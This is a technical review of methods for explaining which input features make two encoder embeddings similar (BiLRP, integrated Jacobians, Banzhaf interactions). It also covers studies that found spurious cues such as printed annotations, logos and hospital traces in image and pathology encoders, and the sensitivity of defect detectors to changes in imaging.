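| | Fish in copy 2 | Person in copy 2 |
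|---|---|---|
| Fish in copy 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person in copy 1 | 0 | 9 |

BiLRP works through individual coordinates, but rotating the representation does not change its result if the last step uses plain LRP without $\gamma$. For example, rotating the toy representation by 45 degrees gives one coordinate a map with 0.71 on the fish and −2.12 on the person, and the other a map with 0.71 on the fish and 2.12 on the person. Multiplying the maps' values and summing over the two coordinates gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for fish–fish, 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 for person–person, and −1.5 + 1.5 = 0 for fish–person, the same as before the rotation.

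To test BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues trained a small network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits. The network made almost no errors, so a correct explanation had to link the matching digits. BiLRP's links agreed with the true ones better than links from the network's second derivatives, which included spurious negative scores. Vasileiou and Eberle ran a similar test on text, with a model they had trained to count the nouns two sentences share. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true links, BiLRP scored 0.81, direct multiplication of the word vectors 0.67 and second derivatives 0.62. The model's counts on new sentences had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts, so some of BiLRP's shortfall may reflect the model's mistakes.

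### Cost and missing shares

The table of pairs grows with the square of the number of input features. Eberle and colleagues used images of 128 × 128 pixels, so two images have about 268 million pixel pairs. Summing the scores within blocks of 8 × 8 pixels leaves 256 patches per image and about 65,500 pairs. Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to show that a medical encoder matched X-rays by their printed annotations. They draw the result as lines between patches and leave out lines with scores near zero.

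BiLRP also needs $2d$ backward passes per pair, or 4,096 for ResNet-50. Eberle and colleagues reduced this by randomly projecting the representation onto 100 dimensions, which roughly preserves dot products. With 768 dimensions and no projection, Vasileiou and Eberle needed about two minutes per sentence pair. The maps for one input do not depend on the other input, so an auditor can store and reuse them. A collection of 1,000 images has 499,500 pairs but needs only 1,000 sets of maps.

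Eberle and colleagues proved that the scores add up exactly to the dot product for networks of rectifier layers (which replace negative values with zero) without biases (constants that neurons add to their inputs). With biases, the sum can differ from the dot product. Suppose the toy encoder's fish coordinate were fish + 1. It would equal 2 for both copies and add 4 to the dot product. Plain LRP would attribute only 1 of each 2 to the fish, so fish–fish would still score 1. The other 3 would come from the constant multiplied by itself or by a fish, and would belong to no pair of features. Released encoders generally have biases, so an auditor should compare the sum of the scores with the actual dot product before relying on the picture.

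### Integrated Jacobians

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) extends Integrated Gradients to two inputs. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to dual encoders such as CLIP, which use a different encoder for each input.

For an image $a$ and a caption $b$, the method starts from uninformative references: a black image $r^a$ and a string of padding symbols $r^b$. A Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input feature. Averaging it over $N$ points on the straight line from the reference to the real input gives an integrated Jacobian, $J^a$ for the image and $J^b$ for the caption. The score for image feature $i$ and caption feature $j$ is

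$$A_{ij} = (a_i - r^a_i) \left( \sum_{k=1}^{d} J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj} \right) (b_j - r^b_j)$$

The image and text terms separate because each encoder processes only its own input. If the toy encoder serves as both the image and text encoder and the references are zero, the derivatives are 1 and 3, and the scores are again 1 for fish–fish and 9 for person–person. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, notes that BiLRP also multiplies two Jacobian-like tables, but computes them with its layer rules instead of averaging derivatives.

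The scores add up to

$$s(a, b) - s(r^a, b) - s(a, r^b) + s(r^a, r^b)$$

where $s$ is the dot product of the two embeddings. This equals the similarity only if the three terms with a reference come to zero, and a constant in the encoder can prevent that, just as it does for BiLRP. Möller and colleagues removed these terms by subtracting the reference's embedding from every other embedding and fine-tuning the model. For their best model, this lowered the rank correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.876 to 0.859. The loss is small, but the explanation then applies to the altered model and not to the one its developers released. Moeller and colleagues leave CLIP unaltered and treat the three terms as approximately zero, which an auditor can check by computing them.

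Integrated Jacobians require access to the model's derivatives and can require many steps. For one sentence encoder, 50 steps were enough to explain similarity in terms of a late layer, with an average error of 0.005, but explanations in terms of the earliest layers had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps. Moeller and colleagues therefore explain similarity in terms of the second-to-last hidden layer of CLIP's encoders. At that layer, each patch's vector also contains information from other patches, so a high score for a patch in one corner does not prove that the information came from that corner.

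The main test used photographs with annotator-drawn boxes around objects mentioned in the captions. For OpenAI's CLIP, the patch with the highest score for an object's name fell inside the object's box in 79.0% of cases on the COCO collection, against 54.6% for the next best method. Removing patches in order of score also reduced the similarity faster than with any of the alternatives, most of which did little better than a random order. The gap between methods was smaller when removing words, and a method that fits a simpler model to masked inputs sometimes did better.

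Multiplying the vectors of patches and words directly scored only 21.4% on the box test with the final vectors and 38.1% with the hidden ones. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) proposes this kind of matching for pairs of images, as an alternative to BiLRP that needs less compute. The matching is better justified in networks that average the patch vectors in their last step, because the dot product of two averages is the average dot product over all pairs of patches. But the proposed method uses cosines instead of dot products and draws links for only the 20 highest, so the links do not add up to the similarity.

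Negative scores are harder to interpret. When two objects appeared in both the image and the caption, the score between a name and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between a name and the other object was negative in 65.6%. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP often penalises mismatches. As further evidence, they replaced an object in the caption with a plausible wrong one, and the score between that word and the image region fell in 95.2% of cases on COCO, but in only 74.1% on automatically generated captions. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) uses the same method to predict where people look, but discards negative scores as generally unreliable. A pattern of negative scores over many images is better evidence than a single negative score.

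### Removing patches and words

An auditor who can obtain only a model's outputs can hide parts of both inputs and record the similarity. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, call their version of this approach FIxLIP. It treats patches and tokens (words or pieces of words) as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the similarity. If $M$ is the set of visible players and $\nu(M)$ the resulting similarity, the method looks for scores that satisfy

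$$\nu(M) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

as closely as possible over many random sets, in the sense of least squares. The number $e_i$ is what player $i$ adds alone, and $e_{ij}$ is what players $i$ and $j$ add only when both are visible. The two toy photographs have four players and 16 possible sets. With dot products as the payoff, the fit is exact: 1 for the two fish together, 9 for the two persons together, and 0 for everything else.

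Each player stays visible with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$, all sets of players count equally and the pair scores are Banzhaf interactions, a measure of joint influence from game theory. Other values give weighted Banzhaf interactions. A high $p$ keeps most of the image and caption intact, which avoids running the encoder on fragments unlike anything in its training data. Baniecki and colleagues found that explanations computed with $p = 0.7$ predicted the similarity better when less than half of the input was missing, and those with $p = 0.3$ did when more than half was.

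An image split into 196 patches and a 30-token caption give CLIP 226 patches and tokens, which form 25,425 pairs to score. Baniecki and colleagues used about 2.1 million similarities per explanation. Because CLIP encodes images and text separately, they could get these by combining about 1,450 masked images with about 1,450 masked captions. For larger inputs, they score only pairs among, for instance, the 72 patches and tokens that are individually most important. This selection could exclude a patch whose positive and negative interactions cancel.

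One comparison of explanation methods used grids of four images, with captions that named between one and four of the pictured objects. The score was the share of an explanation's weight that fell on correct links between names and images. A positive link is correct if it connects a name to the image of that object, and a negative link is correct if it connects a name to a different image. Assigning link weights at random would give a score of 0.25.

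| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map from gradients (Grad-ECLIP) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Heat map from masking (Shapley values) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Weighted Banzhaf interactions, $p$ = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

With four names in the caption, the heat maps were close to chance because they did not link each name to its own image. Integrated Jacobians did best with two or more objects, but Banzhaf interactions were better at finding which sets of patches and words keep the similarity high or low. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to the terms that integrated Jacobians leave out, which are the effects of single patches or words and of pairs within the same image or caption. The comparison somewhat favours their Banzhaf interactions, which they both fitted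 and tested on masked inputs. Integrated Jacobians did better in this test at showing which word matched which region, but an auditor needs the model's weights to use them.

In FIxLIP's explanation for a photograph of a doll hanging between two parking meters, the strongest link was between the word "doll" in the caption and a patch of the image with the word "dollar" on it. A heat map on the image could have highlighted the lettering without showing which word in the caption it matched.

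The method became less accurate as the number of patches grew, and it ignores effects that need three or more players. Later work has mostly reduced the computation required. With budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 model calls, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) obtains better explanations than the original fit. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) derives pair scores from ordinary heat-map methods in much less time, and these scores often beat those of the slower methods on the grid test. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to a medical image-text encoder.

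### Which words make two sentences similar

Search engines and similar systems compare texts by their embeddings, and the same explainability methods show which words match. Vasileiou and Eberle studied pairs of biomedical sentences with SBERT, a version of the language model BERT trained to compare sentences. In the pairs SBERT rated most similar, the strongest links between words included "leukemia–leukemia" and "cancer–cancer". Matching identical words works when two sentences make the same claim, but less well when they share vocabulary and differ in meaning, for instance because one contains a negation. The model's errors were indeed larger for pairs that experts had rated as dissimilar.

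Some matches that raised the similarity score had no meaning. When BERT's token vectors were averaged, a simple way to get a sentence embedding, the largest positive contribution over a whole test collection came from pairing the two sentences' end markers. Every sentence has an end marker, so matching them doesn't show whether two sentences agree. The contribution was much smaller in SBERT.

A few strong token pairs do not always account for the predicted similarity. Möller and colleagues found that the top 5% of pairs, ranked by absolute score, added up to 77% of the predicted similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. They had to include 78% of all pairs to bring the deviation below 5 points. Showing only the strongest pairs can therefore leave out much of what produced the predicted similarity, including negative pairs that offset them.

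### From single pairs to a dataset

Eberle and colleagues argue that one pair can be enough to choose between two models. On a single pair of historical astronomical tables, their purpose-built network matched the digits, while a general image network also matched the tables' borders. An auditor can learn from one pair that an encoder can match borders, but not how often it does. An auditor who picks striking examples may therefore give a false impression of the rate.

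Summarising many explanations requires categories that recur across inputs, such as parts of speech. Vasileiou and Eberle explained all 1,379 sentence pairs in a test collection and added up the scores for each combination of parts of speech, such as noun–noun or noun–verb. They found the effect of the closing markers this way. For the biomedical sentences, they compared the quarter of pairs with the highest predicted similarity to the quarter with the lowest.

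Patches of different photographs have no such common categories, since the upper left corner may show sky in one and a face in another. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, use the learned features of a sparse autoencoder instead. If feature $k$ has direction $v_k$ and is present in the vectors $h$ and $h'$ in amounts $u_k$ and $u'_k$, its score is

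$$e_k(h, h') = \big[s(h, h') - s(h - u_k v_k,\, h')\big] + \big[s(h, h') - s(h,\, h' - u'_k v_k)\big]$$

A feature's score for a pair of inputs is the drop in similarity after removing the feature from one vector, plus the drop after removing it from the other. In the toy example, removing the person from either vector lowers the dot product from 10 to 1, so the person scores 18. The fish scores 2, and the total is 20, twice the dot product. Averaging each feature's scores over all pairs in a group gives an explanation for the whole group.

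Roberts and colleagues tested whether a linear formula could recover the cosine similarity of two images from the pair's 1,500 feature scores. Across six encoders, the scores explained 94% of the variation in similarity, compared with 73% for scores obtained by blurring parts of the images. The feature scores therefore retain most of the information about similarity, but this result doesn't show that each feature means what its example images suggest. When the researchers applied the method to DINOv3 with photographs of clothing, one of the five main reasons the model represented two striped tops as similar appeared to be the contrast between garment and background.

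Averaging over random pairs can also hide a flaw. If 5% of scans carry a printed marker, both scans carry it in only about 0.25% of random pairs, so its contribution almost disappears from the mean. Sampling pairs that the encoder rates as highly similar makes such a marker more likely to appear. An auditor who finds one can then label the scans that carry it and check whether their vectors cluster together. Kauffmann and colleagues did this for logos on trucks, using t-SNE, which plots vectors on a plane and keeps near neighbours close.

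Roberts and colleagues also use their scores to search for pairs that are similar for the same reasons as a given pair. They rank candidate pairs by the dot product of their feature scores with those of the given pair. For two striped shirts, this search found other striped shirts, while a search for pairs with the same overall similarity found plain ones. They show only four such searches and report no error rate, but an auditor could use the same procedure to check whether a suspicious match is an isolated case.

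## Wrong reasons found in image, X-ray and inspection models

Similarity explanations have exposed flaws in several widely used image encoders. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, examined four versions of ResNet-50: CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and PubMedCLIP, which is CLIP further trained on radiology images and captions. They then measured how classifiers built on these encoders performed when conditions changed. They also studied systems that look for manufacturing defects. The figures for these experiments come from the study's 2024 preprint and its supplement.

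### Printed annotations on chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues used PubMedCLIP to detect COVID-19, imitating the early months of the pandemic, when few scans of infected patients were available. They combined 2,597 negative scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all from one hospital, with 535 scans (342 positive and 193 negative) from a GitHub collection with many sources. They fitted a linear classifier to the frozen representations of 2,992 scans and tested it on the other 140, with no patient in both sets.

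The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative scans, was 88.6%. On the GitHub scans alone it was 75.2%, and the classifier called 40% of the negative scans positive. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| Test scans | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, GitHub | 70 | 6 |
| Negative, GitHub | 25 | 10 |
| Negative, NIH | 45 | 0 |

The counts imply a balanced accuracy of 75.7% on the GitHub scans, so the reported 75.2% may contain a small error. With only 25 negative GitHub scans, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 61%. But ten errors in 25 scans from one collection and none in 45 from the other would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

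BiLRP, the method that divides a similarity among pairs of image patches, linked the printed annotations on one positive scan to those on another. This matters for the classifier because its score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training scans:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i \langle f(x), f(x_i) \rangle + \theta$$

Here $x_i$ is a training scan, $\alpha_i$ is its learned weight and $\theta$ is a constant. If annotations account for much of the dot products, they can also account for much of the score. In heat maps of the classifier's output, annotations did provide much of the evidence for COVID-19, and marks in the upper right corner provided evidence against it.

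Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the false positives to a mismatch between the two collections. NIH scans made up 94% of the negative training examples, so the classifier learned to associate their marks with a negative result. Negative GitHub scans had different marks and were often classified as positive. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by erasing the marks. Every positive scan came from GitHub, so other differences between the collections could also have contributed. They also had no supervised X-ray network for comparison, so it is unclear whether training with labels would have avoided the problem.

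BiLRP needed neither diagnoses nor records of where each scan came from. Comparing accuracy across collections would have revealed the same weakness, but would have required those records and a finished classifier. With BiLRP, a person still had to look at the maps, recognise the highlighted patches as lettering and know that lettering is not a sign of disease. The published examples also pair scans with the same diagnosis, so diagnoses were used to choose which examples to show.

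### A logo on garbage trucks

Kauffmann and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to tell apart eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet. They compared CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. For CLIP, BiLRP linked the logos in the lower left corners of two photographs of garbage trucks, while for SimCLR and Barlow Twins it linked the trucks themselves.

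To measure the effect, they inserted a similar logo into all 400 truck test images. For the fish, they used an object detector to find the images that included people, then reduced the weight of the most common classes among them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
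| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, or 18 images, and hardly affected the other encoders. CLIP's mistakes also suggest that the logo was the cause. With the logo present, 55.1% of its errors were trucks that it labelled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. This is stronger evidence than the X-ray result because the researchers changed only one thing in each image.

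For the original truck images, the accuracies in the supplement's text differ from those in the table. For CLIP, the text gives 86.6% and the table gives 85.0%. With 400 images, accuracy must be a multiple of 0.25%, so 86.6% is impossible, while 85.0% corresponds to exactly 340 correct answers.

### People holding fish

In photographs of people holding coho salmon, BiLRP showed that CLIP responded mainly to the people's faces, SimCLR and Barlow Twins mainly to their bodies, and only the supervised network mainly to the fish. A classifier can do well by using people as a cue because they appear much more often with some species than with others. Reducing the weight of the common classes makes this cue less useful.

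The drops in accuracy are harder to interpret than the truck result. Every encoder scored lower on both subsets than on the full test set, which could not happen if the subsets only divided the test images between them. The reweighting must therefore explain part of the drop, perhaps because it gave difficult species more weight. Even the supervised network lost 2.0 points on the images with people.

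Barlow Twins is the clearest case. It lost 7.5 points, and its accuracy was 5.5 points lower on images with people than on images without them. SimCLR lost 3.6 points but did about equally well on both subsets, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence that people misled it. Its errors are stronger evidence. For both SimCLR and Barlow Twins, more than 70% of the misclassified images with people were assigned to the six species that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

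The supervised network had an advantage in this comparison because it had already trained on labels for these same trucks and fish. BiLRP showed a different weakness in its representation, which matched one truck's wheels with another truck's roof as if truck parts were interchangeable. This does little harm when the task is to identify trucks, but it could matter for a task that depends on the parts.

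### Explaining an anomaly score by frequency

Factories often have many images of defect-free products and few of defective ones. An anomaly detector therefore learns only from the defect-free images and scores each new image by how unusual it is. An inspector sets a cut-off and rejects any product that scores above it.

Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector that they call D2Neighbors, which compares images pixel by pixel and uses no encoder. For a new image $x$ and $N$ stored images $u_j$ of sound products, the score is

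$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\gamma \|x-u_j\|^2}\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the nearest stored images dominate the score. A heat map of the score can show which pixels contributed, but not whether they did so through a broad stain or fine grain. Telling these apart requires an explanation in terms of frequencies, where low frequencies describe gradual changes across an image and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next.

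*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for explaining a model's output in terms of frequencies without retraining the model. The method adds one layer that converts the input to frequencies and another that converts it back. The model receives the same input as before, so its output does not change, but an attribution method can now assign scores to the frequencies. With layer-wise relevance propagation, these scores have the same total as the scores for the original input.

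For a network that identifies a speaker's sex from a raw voice recording, the ordinary explanation spread the relevance over all the loud parts of the recording, which revealed little. The frequency explanation concentrated the relevance between 180 and 200 hertz and at multiples of those frequencies, a pattern typical of female voices.

For images, Kauffmann and colleagues use the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$. The patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, so the squared distance between two images is the sum of the squared distances along each pattern. If $\delta = x - u$ is the difference between the images, then

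$$\|\delta\|^2 = \sum_k (v_k^\top \delta)^2 = \sum_k \sum_i \delta_i\, [v_k]_i\, (v_k^\top \delta)$$

Each term on the right belongs to one pixel $i$ and one frequency $k$. For example, suppose an image has two pixels and differs from a stored image by 3 in the first and 1 in the second. The squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. With two pixels there are only two patterns, a low frequency in which both pixels change together and a high frequency in which they change in opposite directions. The terms are:

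| | Low frequency | High frequency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Second pixel | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The last column is the ordinary heat map, and the bottom row is the explanation by frequency. When there are several stored images, the method first divides the anomaly score among them, giving most of it to the nearest, and then divides each share in this way.

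### Better resizing and missed defects

The inspection images came from MVTec-AD, which covers 15 kinds of product. Kauffmann and colleagues kept the five on which D2Neighbors did well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Its average F1 score on these was 0.92. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the defects and raises few false alarms.

Much of the relevance fell on real defects, but a noticeable part fell on the background. The frequency explanation showed that this part came mostly from high-frequency detail, such as specks on the pills and individual toothbrush hairs. The defects appeared mainly at middle frequencies.

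High-frequency detail can disappear when a factory changes its software. The researchers had shrunk the original images to fit the detector, using a fast method that keeps some pixels and discards the rest, which leaves the result grainy. When they resized the test images with a better method that smooths while shrinking, D2Neighbors' F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defective products it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

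Better images led to more missed defects because they lowered every anomaly score. Suppose grain in the new image and grain in the stored image each add 20 to the squared distance between them, and a defect adds 10. A sound product then scores 40 and a defective one 50, so an inspector might set the cut-off at 45. Smoothing removes the grain from new images but not from the stored ones, so the scores fall to 20 and 30, and both products pass because they are below the cut-off.

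The drop in F1 depended on how the detector measured distance. When it summed absolute differences instead of squared ones, which gives more weight to small differences spread across the image, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.74. F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.83 with fourth powers, which emphasise the largest differences.

PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, is closer to the systems people build on foundation models. It runs each image through a frozen network and compares the features of each patch with stored ones. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85, mostly because of toothbrushes, where F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64. No other product lost more than 0.04. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that smoothing made the thin bent bristles that count as defects too faint to show up in the frozen network's features.

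F1 and the rate of missed defects both depend on the cut-off, so they cannot show whether a detector has stopped ranking defective products above sound ones or only needs a new cut-off, as in the example with the scores of 20 and 30.

### Training method or training data

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these flaws come more from the training method than from the data. Their main reason is that encoders made different mistakes on the same photographs, and each encoder's mistakes fit its pretraining task. Text and faces help with matching captions, while people in the centre help with matching crops. A logo in a corner is little help in matching crops, which may be why SimCLR and Barlow Twins ignored it. They also argue that anomaly detectors trained without labels cannot learn which frequencies to ignore, whereas supervised networks can learn this from their labels.

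The comparison between SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised network supports this argument, since all three learned from ImageNet photographs. The comparison with CLIP is less informative because CLIP differed in both training data and task. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in data by training two encoders with the same architecture on the same 10 million images, one with CLIP's method and the other with DINO, which uses images alone. A linear probe on ImageNet was about equally accurate for both, at 65.8% and 66.4%.

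They then searched for pairs of images that one encoder rated as very similar and the other did not. CLIP matched images by type of object or by text, and DINO matched them by colour and style. Images of different single letters and digits had an average cosine similarity of 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated them more. A language model that answered questions about images scored 47.5% on questions about text with the CLIP encoder and 40.0% with DINO. The training method alone can therefore change how strongly an encoder represents text.

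But the captions matter too. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) found text in about 55% of the images in LAION-2B, a large public collection, and many captions repeated it. They trained a CLIP model on 107 million image-caption pairs after removing images in which software had detected text. When they showed it pictures of words, the average similarity between each picture and its word was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. A model trained on a similar number of unfiltered pairs from another collection scored 0.268. All three models were trained to match images with captions, so this task produces a strong response to text mainly when captions repeat the text in the images.

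Supervised training does not reliably prevent reliance on logos either. Kauffmann and colleagues note that earlier work found this reliance in supervised classifiers for the same garbage truck class. *SLANT* (2024) cites a similar case in which models ranging from a ResNet-50 to CLIP used a Chinese watermark to recognise cartons. The training method clearly influences which irrelevant features an encoder emphasises. But Kauffmann and colleagues never varied the data while keeping the method fixed, so their experiments cannot show that the method matters more than the data.

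### Tests on newer encoders

No one appears to have repeated the whole study on newer encoders, but other researchers have tested parts of it. *From What to How* (2025) examined CLIP models built on vision transformers, which have largely replaced ResNet-50. Its procedure automatically flagged internal components that contributed unusually strongly to a class, and people then inspected them. This revealed more than 220 failures, including some caused by text in images, though larger models did better. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced CLIP's response to text to particular attention heads in the later layers, so the weakness is not limited to ResNet-50.

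Encoders trained without captions may also be influenced by text in images. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed about 1,500 words on photographs and compared each result with a control image that had a scrambled patch in the same place. They used the average difference between the two representations as a vector for the word. In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of country names had their capital among their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 55% in a CLIP model and at most 2% in the older DINOv2 models. In one of those two DINOv3 models, the vector for a word such as "tiger" was usually closer to photographs of what the word named than to photographs of any of 999 other classes.

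DINOv3 trained mainly on public Instagram posts, and Gjølbye and colleagues do not know whether it learned these associations from the surrounding pictures or from words that appeared together. The smallest DINOv3 model they tested placed no capital among the nearest neighbours. They did not test whether later classifiers rely on the text, so their result is a reason to check for this, not evidence that it happens. Still, an auditor cannot rule out a response to lettering just because an encoder never saw a caption.

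Defect detectors remain sensitive to changes in imaging. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tested eight of them with simulated noise, blur, and changes in colour and perspective. It measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random defective image higher than a random defect-free one, so the results do not depend on a cut-off. The detector that did best on the unaltered images fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and another from 90.7% to 48.6%, about the same as guessing.

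Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Renormaly*, investigated whether the encoder causes such losses. They built detectors on frozen DINOv3, DINOv2, CLIP and an older supervised network, and tested them on photographs taken under changed conditions. Where a change clearly reduced the detectors' performance, the average loss ranged from 19.9 points of AUROC for DINOv3 to 45.2 for CLIP. They then added 16 images of defect-free products taken under the new conditions to the stored images, without changing the encoder. This typically recovered 93% or more of the loss.

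The representations had therefore kept most of the information needed to find the defects, and the main problem was that the stored images were out of date. Outdated stored images may also explain part of the loss after resizing, since those detectors compared smooth new images with grainy old ones. Kauffmann and colleagues instead blurred both the stored and the new images, which restored most of the lost accuracy. An auditor who finds that an anomaly score depends on fine grain should update the stored images and the cut-off before concluding that the encoder needs replacing.

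## Testing for traces of hospital, scanner and camera

Pathology laboratories cut tissue into thin sections, stain them pink and purple, and scan the slides. Laboratories differ in how they do this, and the differences affect the whole image, as JPEG compression and sensor noise do in ordinary photographs. Heat maps are poor at showing whether an encoder depends on these differences. Suppose an encoder responds to how deeply a laboratory stains its slides. Cell nuclei take up most of the purple stain, so a heat map would probably highlight the nuclei. The map would look reassuring because pathologists also look for cancer there.

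Methods that hide parts of an image can also miss the trace, because the visible parts still carry it. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, covered the middle 95% of each photograph and trained classifiers to predict the camera's manufacturer from the representation of the rest. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifiers were right more than 20% of the time for every encoder trained on captions, and more than 30% for some. Hiding one small patch at a time would therefore probably change the prediction little. The frequency explanations in the previous section could show that an encoder responds to fine grain, but not that the grain identifies a particular scanner.

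### Predicting the hospital from the representation

Archives often record which hospital a slide came from, and digital cameras write their manufacturer, aperture and exposure time into the image file. These details are nuisance variables if they should not affect the task. An auditor who has them can test whether the representation encodes them, without interpreting any picture.

An auditor can test for traces of the hospital by training a linear probe to predict the hospital from an image's representation. The auditor sets aside all images of some patients and trains the probe on the rest. If the probe does much better than guessing on the patients set aside, the representations contain a trace of the hospital.

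In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) applied this test to nine pathology encoders. For lung tumours from five sources, probes on most encoders identified the source of more than 90% of image patches, where guessing would give 20%. For lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals, the probes were almost perfect. Standardising the slides' colours beforehand removed only part of the trace. With most encoders, accuracy stayed above 80% for the lung tumours and above 97% for the lymph nodes. Each collection covered one organ and one disease, and the lung patients were similar across sources, so differences between patients probably explain little of the probes' accuracy.

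### Control tasks for probes

A probe can score well for reasons other than a hospital trace, such as its own flexibility. A linear classifier with 2,048 input coordinates and a constant term can fit almost any labelling of up to 2,049 examples, including a random one. Its accuracy on the training examples is therefore weak evidence of a hospital trace, and its accuracy on held-out images can also mislead if they resemble the training images too closely.

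A control task checks for this by training the same probe on made-up labels. For example, an auditor could randomly give each slide one of five invented hospital names. If patches from the same slide appear in both the training and the test set, the probe can predict the invented name by identifying the slide. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), which used nine prostate slides from a single hospital, classifiers identified a patch's slide from its representation 81% to 90% of the time, against 11% by chance. If the auditor instead keeps all patches of a slide together, accuracy on the invented names should fall to about 20%, because nothing links a new slide to its name. If accuracy on the real hospital names stays well above this level, the probe must be using something that slides from the same hospital share.

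A probe might also rely on the content of the image, predicting a long lens because the photograph shows a bird. To prevent this, Ramos and colleagues covered most of each photograph, after checking that encoders could no longer recognise the subject. They also kept each photographer's pictures on one side of the split. Accuracy was higher without the covering, which suggests that the subject reveals something about the camera. To study compression and resizing, they assigned the settings to images at random, so that the settings were unrelated to the subject.

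*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) compared 20 pathology encoders with a version of DINOv2 trained on ordinary photographs. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified which hospital lymph-node patches came from with 91% balanced accuracy using DINOv2's representations, and with 91% to 100% using those of the pathology encoders. The differences between hospitals are therefore clear enough in the images for an encoder to pick up without specialising in tissue.

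### Present in the vector, or dominant in it

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that it will affect a task. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, (10 × tumour, hospital), where tumour and hospital are each −1 or 1. A linear probe can predict the hospital perfectly, but two tumour patches from different hospitals are only 2 apart, while a tumour patch and a normal patch from the same hospital are 20 apart. If the encoder outputs (tumour, 10 × hospital) instead, the probe is just as accurate, but the distances are swapped and a patch's nearest neighbours come from its own hospital.

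To tell these encoders apart, an auditor can find the $k$ images whose representations are closest to each image's, usually by cosine similarity, and count how many share its disease and how many share its hospital. The auditor fits no model, so the counts describe the representation itself. They are most relevant to search, clustering and nearest-neighbour classification. They are less informative about a classifier with learned weights, which can give the hospital direction no weight.

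De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned the counts into a robustness index:

$$R_k = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same medical centre}}$$

Both numbers are totals over all images, with $k = 50$. If images have on average 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index is 30/40 = 0.75. A value below 1 means the centre shapes the neighbourhoods more than the cancer type does.

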